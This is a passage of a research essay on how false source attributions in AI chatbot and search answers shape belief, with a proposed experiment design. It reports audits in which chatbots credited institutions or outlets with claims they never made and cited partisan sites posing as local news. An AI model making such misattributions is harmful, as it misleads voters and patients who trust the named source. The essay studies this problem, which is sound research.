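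Warren and colleagues analysed this version together with three others that used labels or percentages to show high or low confidence. On average, people rated answers marked as high-confidence 3.77 for accuracy and those marked as low-confidence 3.62, a gap of about 0.16 SD. The gap did not depend significantly on whether the answer was correct or on which format people saw, so a claim of expert agreement may well raise accuracy ratings as much for a wrong answer as for a right one. However, like the oldest credibility experiments, this analysis compares an endorsement with a warning. If half the gap comes from the warning, the endorsement adds about 0.08 SD. The endorsement was also attributed to "plant experts", a vaguer source than the BBC.

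Of these researchers, only He and Liu measured opinions on policy. They asked participants before and after the essay task how much they agreed with a proposal, such as universal health care in the United States. Of the four layouts, only a sidebar with source cards beside the text significantly increased agreement compared with showing no sources, and no layout had an effect of its own on the answer's credibility. One significant result out of four could be due to chance. It is also hard to interpret, because the statistical model lets the sidebar's effect vary with the number of citations, so the main figure is the estimated effect of a sidebar with no citations.

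All these effects are smaller than the 0.21 SD from the BBC experiment, and there are good reasons to expect this. A numeral or icon is easier to overlook than a broadcaster's logo. Participants judged whole answers, most of which would have sounded reasonable even without a source. A name also helps most when a reader is unsure of the claim, and people mildly doubted the WhatsApp messages, whereas the uncited replies in the study by Ding and colleagues already scored 7.7 out of 10.

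The evidence is a reason to lower the estimate for AI answers somewhat, but not to the level of the link experiments. For a doubtful claim with a trusted institution's name in the same sentence, an effect of about 0.15 SD seems reasonable, with a range of 0.05 to 0.3. That figure is a judgement, chosen between the results of two kinds of experiment, neither of which tested this case directly. For a bare link beside a claim, 0.07 SD is closer.

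### The assistant as a second source

An institution's name should persuade readers less if they doubt the assistant that cites it. But the assistant may have some authority of its own, and then both it and the institution's name make a false attribution more believable.

Labelling a text as AI-written seems to reduce trust in it only slightly. Li and Aral showed one group their nine answers in the format of an ordinary Google result and told them that AI had not written the text. Trust was only 0.043 points higher than for the same text labelled as AI, and the reshuffling test gave a p-value of 0.27. Willingness to share was 0.141 points higher, a difference less likely to be due to chance. The evidence for a difference in trust is weak, although Li and Aral state in their abstract that people trust AI search less than traditional search.

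*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) compared an AI's authority with an organisation's. Its 1,000 participants rated the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw only the headlines, a second also saw labels from GroundNews, which classifies news coverage as left, centre or right, and a third also saw ChatGPT's verdict on whether the headline was accurate.

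Despite the paper's title, GroundNews raised average ratings slightly more than ChatGPT did. The average is a poor test of ChatGPT's influence, though, because its verdicts were mixed. People rated headlines highest when ChatGPT called them accurate and lowest when it called them inaccurate. Some of that difference must come from the headlines themselves, since ChatGPT presumably rejected the less plausible ones. GroundNews's labels also classified political leaning, while ChatGPT's judged accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether people defer more to an AI or to an institution.

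A fourth group, more relevant to false attributions, saw GroundNews's labels reversed, so coverage the company had classed as left-leaning appeared as right-leaning. In effect, the researchers credited GroundNews with judgements it had not made. The false labels still raised average ratings above those of the group with no labels. With the real labels, people gave higher ratings to headlines from their own side, and the reversed labels weakened or reversed that preference. Participants apparently relied on the label at least as much as on the headline itself. Hoq and colleagues tested headlines and political labels, not factual claims in AI answers, but their participants did follow false judgements presented under a real organisation's name.

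An AI assistant is less persuasive when people think it favors the other political side. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans each discussed with ChatGPT an economic belief they held but most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT was instructed to stay truthful and had three turns to change their minds. Among participants who received no warning beforehand, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

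Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. In the strongest version, they also read about political donations or remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Their agreement fell by only 0.86 points, 28% less than without the warning (95% interval 16% to 40%). The share who gave up the belief entirely was 22%, compared with 34% without the warning. A general warning that AI systems can be biased and are not "definitive sources of truth" had no detectable effect.

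The 28% is probably a slight underestimate. People selected for holding a view tend to express it less strongly when asked again, whatever happens in between, so persuasion did not cause all of the 1.20-point change. Transcripts show that warned participants wrote more and argued more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

We don't know how much such a warning would weaken a false attribution. If it reduced the effect by the same 28%, a cue effect of 0.15 SD would fall to 0.11 SD. The reduction could be larger, because a reader can judge an argument on its merits even if she distrusts the person making it, but she has little reason to believe a report of what the statistics office found unless she trusts whoever is reporting it. However, many people who think ChatGPT leans left may still assume that it quotes a statistics office correctly. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not measure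 either possibility.

Political mismatch mattered much less in research on fact-checking chatbots. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) set up one chatbot to express left-leaning views and search left-leaning outlets, and another to do the same on the right. Both ran on GPT-5.1, opened each reply with a verdict and were told to cite at least three sources. The 705 American participants rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, questioned a chatbot about each headline and then rated them again. Participants used both chatbots in the first study and chose one in the second.

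| Average change in trust, 1–5 scale | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, chatbot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, chatbot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People moved toward the chatbot's verdict whether or not it was right and whether or not the chatbot shared their politics. A political mismatch reduced the gain only in the first study, and only for true headlines that were far from the participant's views. This need not contradict the 28% result, because nobody told these participants that a chatbot was biased against them. They saw a list of outlets it would use, then a reply with evidence, often including a fact-checking site.

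The wrong verdicts came with citations, so some probably credited outlets with things they had not reported. Others may have accurately repeated an outlet's own mistake, and He and colleagues did not separate the two. They also did not assign errors at random. The chatbots got between about 9% and 20% of headlines wrong or called them unverifiable, and people may well have found these headlines hard to judge too. The changes also reflect the whole reply, including its arguments, so they don't isolate the effect of a citation.

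In the table, wrongly calling a true headline false lowered trust in it two to four times as much as wrongly calling a false headline true raised trust in it. This difference is still worth testing with attributions. If readers treat them the same way, an assistant would do more damage by inventing an institution's denial, as Perplexity did with the Georgian broadcaster and Elon Musk's salute, than by inventing its support.

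## Which topics and which readers are most exposed?

False attributions are probably most persuasive on narrow factual questions, such as a voting deadline or a drug dose, where readers have no opinion and would defer to one institution. In two tests from 2026, chatbots gave wrong or outdated answers to about one in eight questions about how to vote. The evidence on which readers are most exposed is much weaker.

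### Four conditions

A topic is vulnerable when people have weak prior views on it, when they can't easily check what they read, when one institution is the recognised authority, and when AI answers on it are often wrong. Weak views matter because, as Kumkale and colleagues found, a source's name influences people most when they have no existing attitude. The error rate affects how many readers see a false attribution, not how strongly each of them reacts. Voters' trust in an election office, for example, makes them vulnerable only if chatbots sometimes misreport what the office says.

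Attributions are also easier to check when a topic has a recognised authority, since the authority usually has a website. But few people in the citation experiments opened a source, which limits how many readers this protects.

The table applies the conditions to five topics. The entries are judgements, and nobody seems to have tested the list as a whole.

| Topic | Weak prior views? | Hard to check? | One recognised authority? | Answers often wrong? |
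|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting rules | Yes | No, though few readers check | Yes, the state or local election office | Yes, about one in eight |
| Candidates for lesser offices | Yes, apart from party loyalty | Yes | No | Probably |
| Health advice | Yes on doses, no on vaccine safety | Partly | Often, a health agency or regulator | Audits disagree |
| Economic statistics | Yes on exact figures | No for figures, yes for causes | Yes, the statistics office | Little evidence |
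| War and breaking news | Yes on new events | Yes | Rarely | Yes, especially at first |

### Voting rules

Voting rules come closest to meeting all four conditions. In the United States, they differ between states, counties and precincts, and States United's *AI and Elections* notes that the details change every election cycle. A model that learned last cycle's rules will therefore often be wrong.

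In Arizona, for example, voters whose ballot signature did not match the one on file in 2026 had until Sunday 8 November, five calendar days after Election Day, to fix the problem. Five of six models tested in June gave the old limit of five business days, which would have meant Tuesday 10 November. If an answer attributed the old limit to Arizona's secretary of state, a voter who believed it could turn up two days late and lose her vote, even though none of her opinions had changed.

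The Arizona case comes from an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, asked the six models 150 ordinary voter questions about ten states, in English and in Spanish. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% left out something a voter might need, and 12% were outdated or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes and lawsuits, so the error rate elsewhere may be lower.

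In the other test, run for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots in October, shortly before the midterm elections. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of a story by the American broadcaster NPR, reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% contained an error that could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. The NPR story, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), includes Anthropic's objection that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results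 on the web version.

These error rates are not rates of false attribution, since some wrong answers may accurately cite an official page that is out of date. De la Fuente and colleagues urge election officials to look for such pages. Still, many of the wrong answers probably included an official link, because government sites received 60% of all citations in the answers to ordinary questions, and 95% of those in GPT-5.5's answers.

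The number of citations was also a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-5.5 cited the fewest sources and Google's Gemini the most, yet they were the two most accurate models. Answers with no citations were much worse, and only a third of them were complete, probably because the model had not searched the web.

Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that, in a study by the company Forum AI, nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers to election questions contained at least one factual error. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), the study also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors. A reader who took impressive citations as a sign of accuracy would therefore have done worse than one who ignored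 them. Length may explain some of this, because a long answer with many citations also makes many claims that could be wrong.

### Candidates and concealed ownership

No institution is the recognised authority on which candidate deserves a vote. A realistic false attribution would say that a nonpartisan voter guide ranked one candidate's housing plan first, when the guide had only listed the plans. But the best-documented problem in 2026 was that chatbots correctly named sites that were not what they seemed.

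NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven chatbots on election prompts involving twelve partisan sites that resemble local news. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, with rates from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan, and in 7.7% of the answers a partisan site was the only source credited in the text. NewsGuard built the prompts around these sites, so the share for election questions in general is presumably lower. It also sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside chatbots, which gives it an interest in the result.

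This is concealed ownership, not false attribution. If a chatbot credits a claim to *The Alaska Independent*, one of the sites in question, the site probably did publish it. But the reader doesn't learn that a political organisation, American Independent Media, is behind the site. She may trust it as she would a local newspaper, so the effect on her beliefs could be much the same as that of a false attribution. An audit that only checked whether cited pages supported the answers would miss this.

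NPR found the same problem in U.S. House races. ChatGPT cited a network of sites posing as local news in 19 responses, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, it listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann. Google's products avoided promoting the sites, according to Huo's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026).

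Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes a *Washington Post* test of how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election site controlled by one man. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers to election questions, and Copilot in 75%.

De la Fuente and colleagues, by contrast, found no tendency to cite partisan sources, probably because they asked mainly about rules, which election offices publish in detail. For a little-known House candidate, much of what a search finds may come from the campaign and its allies.

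### War and breaking news

In war reporting, false claims are more likely to be attributed to a news organisation than to an official authority. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes one case. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI replied that the claim came from a report by the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated it. Meta AI warned that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer and again at the end.

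Here propagandists made the false attribution, and the chatbot repeated it without the fake branding that might have shown that the video was fake. A reader who would have distrusted an anonymous clip on social media saw only the magazine's name.

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They asked each chatbot two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the stories most of the time.

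But NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 stories, and some were seven months old, so the chatbots could often find corrections. That is harder with a newer story. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which it links to Russia. One case can't establish a rate, but it suggests that readers are most exposed in the first hours or days of a story, before anyone has published a correction.

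### Health advice and economic statistics

Health questions differ widely in how well they meet the conditions. Many people have firm views on whether vaccines are safe, and in the United States their trust in health agencies depends partly on their political party, but hardly anyone has a view on the starting dose of labetalol. If an AI answer cited a medicines regulator for the fivefold overdose that Warren and colleagues showed to some participants, most readers would have no reason to doubt it.

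The two 2026 audits of Google's AI Overviews differ widely on how often cited pages support health claims. The error rate matters more because AI answers to health questions are common. In late 2024, Li and Aral ran 11,372 real search queries through Google in each of seven countries. AI answers appeared for 51% of health queries, compared with 5% of shopping queries. They appeared for only 1% of queries that mentioned Covid, presumably because Google held them back. A company can therefore reduce exposure on a sensitive topic by not showing AI answers for it.

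Economic figures are easy to look up, so the greater danger is in what an AI answer adds to them. For example, if a statistics office reports that youth employment fell in the year after a rise in the minimum wage, an AI answer might credit the office with finding that the rise caused the fall. A reader who checked the number would find it correct and might not check the causal claim. There is little evidence on how often AI answers make this mistake.

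Li and Aral came across a related error when they searched for government policies to fight inflation. Google's answer included higher government spending and lower taxes, which are measures against *deflation*, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Participants in the link group of their trust experiment saw this answer with its links intact, and inflation was one of the topics on which links significantly raised trust.

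### Do links add more trust on some topics?

Li and Aral's experiment covered nine topics. Links significantly raised trust in the answers on inflation policy, civilian oversight of the police and jobs lost to AI. They made no significant difference on gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccine schedules or climate change. This seems to support the first condition, since most people have firmer views on guns and immigration than on police oversight boards.

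A significant result on one topic and a non-significant result on another do not show that the effects differ. With about 800 people in each group, the estimate for a single topic has a standard error of roughly 0.06 points, so it must reach about 0.12 points to be significant. An estimate of 0.13 would therefore be significant while one of 0.11 would not, though the two are practically the same.

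Li and Aral found a significant effect on three of the nine topics, which is what one would expect if the topic made no difference. If links raised trust on every topic by the overall average of 0.091 points, chance would push the estimate above 0.12 about three times in ten, so roughly three of the nine topics would show a significant effect.

A better approach is to test whether the effects vary between topics more than they would by chance. Li and Aral did this in an analysis they had not planned in advance, comparing a statistical model in which links had the same effect for every topic with one in which the effect could vary. The second model fitted significantly better for trust (p = 0.03 after correction for multiple tests), but not for willingness to share the answer (p = 0.38).

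There is some evidence that the topic matters for trust, but the test does not show which topics are responsible. Links had no significant effect on trust in the answer about vaccine schedules, which should have been among the most affected because most people don't know the schedule and a health agency sets it. General trust in an answer doesn't explain the pattern either, since links made no significant difference to the climate answer, which participants trusted most, or the gun control answer, which they trusted least. The experiment also tested links rather than the name of a recognised authority, so it provides little evidence about the third condition.

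Ding and colleagues found that participants trusted answers to political questions more than other answers. But participants chose their own questions, so those who asked about politics may have differed from the rest or asked easier questions. The higher trust also doesn't mean that citations increased trust more for political questions.

### Which readers?

About one in ten American adults get news from chatbots often or sometimes, according to a 2025 Pew Research Center survey. Among those who get any news this way, only 24% find it easy to tell what is true. Far more people see AI answers without choosing to. De la Fuente and colleagues cite a figure that 60% of Americans report reading AI summaries in search results, which did worse than chatbots in the NPR test. The typical exposed reader may therefore be someone doing an ordinary search.

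Li and Aral compared several groups of readers.

| Comparison | Who trusted AI answers more | Who gained more trust from links |
|---|---|---|
| Education | People with a college degree | People without one |
| Work | People in technology | People in other industries |
| Party | Republicans | Democrats |
| Use of AI | Frequent users | No significant difference |

Where the effect of links differed between groups, it was larger in the group that otherwise trusted AI answers less. Perhaps links reassure people who doubt the assistant, while those who already trust it need no reassurance. If so, scepticism about AI answers may not protect readers from false attributions.

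The differences in the last column are uncertain because Li and Aral estimated the effect separately within each group, which raises the same problem as comparing topics one by one. Some groups were also small. About 130 technology workers saw the links and about 130 saw the same answers without them, so the estimate for technology workers could easily be wrong by 0.2 points in either direction, twice the average effect. The party result is an even less reliable guide to the present, because it dates from spring 2024 and Americans' trust in federal agencies has since shifted sharply along party lines. Li and Aral's results show no significant difference by how often people used AI, although they conclude that links have more influence on people with less experience of it.

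Firmer evidence shows that a reader's language affects how many errors she sees. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked their voting questions in Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%, and the share of outdated or wrong ones rose from 12% to 18%. Every model did worse in Spanish. On questions that contained a false claim about elections, one in six Spanish answers had no links, compared with about 3% of English answers. Without links, there are fewer ways for an answer to misattribute a claim, but Spanish-speaking voters also have no links to check.

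## How can an experiment isolate the effect of a false attribution?

Researchers can isolate the effect of a false attribution by randomly assigning people to read the same AI answer with or without the name of the falsely cited institution. Nobody seems to have run this experiment with invented attributions in AI answers. The result would depend heavily on what the comparison group reads, and a convincing study would need several thousand people.

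### Four comparisons

In the earlier example, an AI answer falsely credits the national statistics office with finding that rent control cut the building of new homes by a tenth. Suppose the claim came from a landlords' association, and the office had reported only that building fell by a tenth in the year after rent control began, without giving a cause. People who read the false attribution give the claim that rent control reduced building an average rating of 55, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The table compares them with four other groups, and all the ratings are invented.

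| What the comparison group reads | Question the comparison answers | Their average belief | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same claim with no source | How much does the office's name add? | 50 | +5 |
| The same claim, credited to the landlords' association | What difference does naming the wrong source make? | 46 | +9 |
| What the office actually reported, credited to the office | How far does the error mislead people who could have had an accurate answer? | 44 | +11 |
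| No answer | How much does the whole answer change belief? | 40 | +15 |

Any of these could reasonably be called the effect of the false attribution, so a study that reports "the effect" without naming the comparison is hard to interpret.

The first comparison measures the cue effect, because only the name differs. The second also includes distrust of the weaker source, as the Yale experiment of 1951 did, and that distrust adds four points here. The second comparison suits cases where an assistant credits the wrong institution, but it can't be made when the model invented the claim, because there is no real source to name.

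In the third comparison, both groups see the office's name and only the content changes. This comparison measures the harm a company would prevent by making its assistant report the office correctly. The fourth includes the claim's own persuasive effect, which accounts for ten of the 15 points. This comparison is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to withhold AI answers on a topic. People who get no AI answer will look elsewhere, so the comparison group should probably see ordinary search results instead of a blank page.

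### A model study

The study described here uses the first comparison for both true and false claims. Each participant reads one AI answer of about 150 words to an ordinary question. The answer contains one of four versions of a key sentence, chosen at random. In this example, rents really rose by 8%.

| | No source | Trusted institution |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | Rents rose by 8% last year. | According to the national statistics office, rents rose by 8% last year. |
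| False claim | Rents rose by 14% last year. | According to the national statistics office, rents rose by 14% last year. |

The answers being compared have to be identical except for the attribution. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) measured how AI answers changed people's beliefs, but its answers varied in the number of facts and statistics as well as the number of citations, so its results can't isolate the effect of the citations.

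The true and false versions should also look alike, or participants might recognise a false claim by its style. For *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), researchers generated all the AI answers in advance so that everyone saw the same text, and edited the incorrect answers to match the correct ones in format and level of detail.

#### Many claims and institutions

Testing one claim about rents isn't enough to estimate the typical effect, even with a huge number of participants. *The Limits and Strengths of Single Topic Experiments* urges caution in generalising from one topic to others. Suppose the cue effect averages five points but varies between claims with a standard deviation of five. A study of a single claim could then precisely measure an effect of zero or ten points, far from the average of five. With 40 randomly chosen claims, the standard error that comes from the choice of claims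 falls to 5 ÷ √40, or about 0.8 points.

The best source of false claims would be real errors that auditors have found in AI answers, just as Skytte sampled real news articles to study party cues. The institutions named as sources should include statistics offices, health agencies and broadcasters. A separate group should rate how much they trust each institution and how plausible they find each claim without a source. Using a separate group avoids the artefact that may have affected Dias and colleagues' study of publishers' names.

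#### One answer or two?

Researchers could save money by showing each person two answers, one with a source and one without, but the first answer may change how people read the second. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows how much bias this causes. Suppose people believe an answer without a source four points less when they have just read one with a source, while the reverse order has no such effect. An estimate that averages the two orders will be too high by half of those four points, so a true effect of five points will look like seven.

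Statistical tests for this problem often miss it. Liu and Zhang still favour the design if researchers explain why the bias should be small and report how large it would have to be to overturn their conclusion. The problem doesn't affect the first answer each person reads, so the main analysis could use only the data from those first answers.

#### Asking about belief before and after

Participants should rate how likely the claim is to be true, from 0 to 100, before and after reading the answer. The first rating could be one of a dozen on different subjects, so that it doesn't stand out. The question should be about the claim ("How likely is it that rents rose by 14% last year?"), not the answer's trustworthiness, which the main citation experiments measured. A question about policy, such as support for rent control, could then test whether a change in belief also changes attitudes.

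Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated six published experiments with 13,163 Americans, asking some people for their views once and others twice. Asking twice reduced the measured effects by about 20%, perhaps because people like to be consistent. But it also roughly halved the standard errors, because the researchers could account for differences in people's initial views.

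Of the six experiments, the one closest to this subject tested party cues. In its three samples, asking twice reduced the measured effect by 25%, 30% and 56%. The researchers could confidently detect only the last reduction, but a study of source cues should still allow for a loss of more than 20%. It could do so by asking a random quarter of participants only after they read the answer, and comparing their results with everyone else's.

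Asking the first question in a separate survey some days earlier may not be safer. Jordan and colleagues found that putting more questions between the two ratings did not reduce the problem, and some people would not return for the second survey. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that the expected gain in precision assumes that no participants drop out in this way.

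#### Noticing, believing and remembering the source

After the belief questions, participants should say which organisation, if any, the answer credited with the claim. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment that labelled comments as written by humans, AI or both, 82.2% of participants correctly identified the label they had been shown. The figure may well be lower for a source named in the middle of an AI answer.

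People can also notice a source without believing it is the real one. In *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026), researchers told 50 people learning to program that their feedback came from a human teaching assistant, and 23 did not believe it. Participants in the model study should therefore also rate how likely it is that the statistics office said what the answer reports. They have to do this after rating the claim, because the question reveals the purpose of the study.

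The main result should include everyone, even people who missed the name. People who notice a source may differ from those who don't, so excluding those who missed it would leave a group that isn't comparable to the control group, which had no name to notice. If 60% noticed the name and it had no effect on the rest, an average effect of five points would mean an effect of about 8.3 points (5 ÷ 0.6) among those who noticed.

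Four weeks later, participants should rate the claim again and try to recall its source. If the office's name added five points at first and two points a month later, its persistence would be 40%. The recall question could be modeled on *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), whose participants stated in a second session whether each of their earlier ideas had come from themselves or from work with AI, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Their answers would help show whether the effect fades because people forget the source, as Hovland and Weiss suspected.

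### Measuring discernment

Crossing true and false claims with named and unnamed sources lets researchers measure discernment:

discernment = average belief in true claims − average belief in false claims

In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) recommend discernment as the main outcome for studies of misinformation, because an intervention that makes people doubt everything looks successful if researchers ask only about false claims. They also advise reporting the effects on true and false claims separately.

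| Average belief, 0–100 | No source | Trusted institution | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 60 | 65 | +5 |
| False claims | 40 | 45 | +5 |
| Discernment | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The change in discernment is (65 − 45) − (60 − 40) = 0. A researcher who reported only that figure might conclude that the name did no harm, although belief in false claims rose by five points. A study of false attributions should therefore report the effect on false claims as its main result.

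Assistants may still have reason to name sources even if names raise belief in true and false claims equally. The experiment puts names on true and false claims equally often, so participants cannot use a name to judge whether a claim is true. In everyday use, most attributions are probably correct. If nine out of ten claims with a trusted name are true, a five-point rise in belief moves readers closer to the truth on nine claims and further from it on one.

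Some source cues help people tell correct claims from incorrect ones. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations that showed the steps and results of a data analysis led people to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate. Unlike an institution's name alone, those citations gave people something to check the claim against.

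*Spotting false news and doubting true news*, by Pfänder and Altay, provides a benchmark for how well people tell true news from false news without AI answers. It pools 303 results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 people in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations (SD). They were also better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, by 0.32 SD.

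Pfänder and Altay found no significant difference in discernment between studies that displayed the news source and studies that didn't (a difference of −0.22 SD, with a 95% interval from −0.47 to 0.03). This is poor evidence about false attributions, because the two groups of studies also differed in other ways. Pfänder and Altay also excluded studies in which researchers invented the false news or altered the true news, so most of the sources displayed were presumably genuine.

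Their results also show that the choice of claims matters. Most of the studies took their false news from fact-checking sites. Three papers used headlines collected automatically soon after publication, and their participants were worse at telling true headlines from false ones and tended to believe too many of them. Errors in AI answers may be harder to spot than famous hoaxes, which is another reason to sample those errors from audits.

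### How many people?

Power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect. Researchers usually aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none. To achieve both, the true effect has to be 2.8 times the standard error of the estimate (1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for 80% power).

With *n* people in each of two groups, the difference between the groups' averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*) SD. For an effect of *d* SD, setting *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) gives *n* = 15.7/*d*² people per group. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula. An effect of 0.1 SD requires 1,568 people per group.

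To test whether the name changes discernment, researchers have to compare its effect on true claims with its effect on false ones. Statisticians call the difference between these two effects an interaction. It involves four averages, so its standard error is √(4/*n*) by the formulas in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), where *n* is the number in each of the four cells. The required *n* is then 31.4/*d*².

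| Effect to detect | Points, if the SD is 25 | Effect on false claims: people per group | Change in discernment: people per cell | Change in discernment: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 5 | 392 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 0.15 SD | 3.75 | 697 | 1,394 | 5,576 |
| 0.1 SD | 2.5 | 1,568 | 3,136 | 12,544 |
| 0.05 SD | 1.25 | 6,272 | 12,544 | 50,176 |

The same arithmetic explains an ambiguous result in the BBC experiment by Vaccari and colleagues. The experiment split 2,580 people into four groups of about 645, which gave it 80% power only for changes in discernment of about 0.22 SD or more. The BBC's name raised belief in false messages by only 0.06 SD more than in true ones, a difference far too small for the study to detect reliably.

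Even the last row of the table may be realistic. If a name raised belief by 0.125 SD for false claims and 0.075 SD for true ones, the average effect would be 0.1 SD and the change in discernment would be 0.05 SD. Detecting that change would take about 50,000 people, 16 times as many as detecting the average effect. Tests of remedies also need larger samples. According to the statistics blog Data Colada, testing whether a second factor removes an effect completely takes at least twice as many people per cell as detecting the effect did, and four times as many if the factor removes only 70% of the effect.

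A sensible target would be 1,568 people in each of the four cells, or 6,272 in total. That is enough to detect an effect of 0.1 SD on false claims and to measure the change in discernment to within about 0.1 SD. Asking participants about their belief beforehand would reduce the number needed. In the three experiments by Jordan and colleagues that compared separate groups, as this one would, asking beforehand reduced effects by about 21% and standard errors by a median of 41%. If the same happened here, about 870 people per cell would be enough, or roughly 3,500 in total.

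The follow-up needs a larger sample. If an initial effect of 0.15 SD fell by half in four weeks, researchers would need about 2,800 people in each group to detect the remaining effect, compared with 697 at the start, and would have to recruit more to allow for dropouts. All these figures are minimums because the formulas don't include the uncertainty added by sampling claims.

### What could distort the result?

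Participants who guess that the study is about sources might report more belief in claims with a named source to please the researchers. This seems to be a minor problem. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for it in five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and concluded that online survey experiments are robust to it. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, reviewed the evidence and found that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

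*hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) reports an argument that participants don't try to please researchers because they are barely reading. If so, they may also miss the source attribution, in which case the study will underestimate its effect on people who read AI answers to learn something.

*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) proposes checking for this kind of distortion by deliberately inducing it. In the model study, researchers could tell one randomly assigned group that they expect people to believe claims more when an answer names a source, and tell another that they expect people to believe them less. If the cue effect is about the same in both groups, participants' guesses about the study's purpose can't explain much of it.

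Participants may also pay too much attention. The BBC experiment had a minimum reading time, and in most studies, asking participants to rate accuracy reminds them to think about it. The direction of the bias is unclear, because careful readers are more likely to notice the name but also more likely to judge the claim on its merits. The model study should therefore set no minimum reading time and show the name in ordinary type with a working link. Participants could also use the answer for a small task, such as replying to a friend's question, before they rate anything.

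### Showing people false claims

The study has to mislead some participants, because people who know that an attribution is false will not respond as ordinary readers do. The consent form can still say that some answers may contain errors. This probably wouldn't spoil the results, since the general warning that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested made no detectable difference.

Some false claims are too dangerous to show even briefly. A participant who closes the browser before the end might act on a wrong drug dose or miss a real voting deadline. For voting rules, researchers could use a past election or a place where no participant lives. For drug doses, they could show only true claims made by a regulator and remove the regulator's name for half the participants. The drug-dose result would estimate the effect of a false attribution only if naming a source raises belief in true and false claims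 about equally. Researchers could test that with harmless claims, such as old rent figures.

Debriefing should name the false claim, explain that the institution never made it, and give the correct information with a link, rather than only mention that some information was inaccurate. Researchers should then ask participants about the claim again to check whether the correction worked. They should also protect the institutions they have falsely cited by marking each answer as research material, in case someone shares a screenshot.

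Debriefing people before the follow-up makes it impossible to measure how long the original effect lasts, because they have learned that the claim is false. One compromise is to delay the debriefing by four weeks for people who saw only harmless claims and to debrief everyone else immediately. Researchers should email the correction to anyone who drops out in the meantime, or the study will leave them misinformed.

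### Surveys, field tests and chat logs

A survey experiment gives the clearest evidence of cause, but its participants read answers to questions they didn't ask. A field test would use real questions from an assistant's users. The assistant's operator could not easily justify adding false attributions to answers, but it could use new software to remove them for a random half of users, so nobody would see more errors than before.

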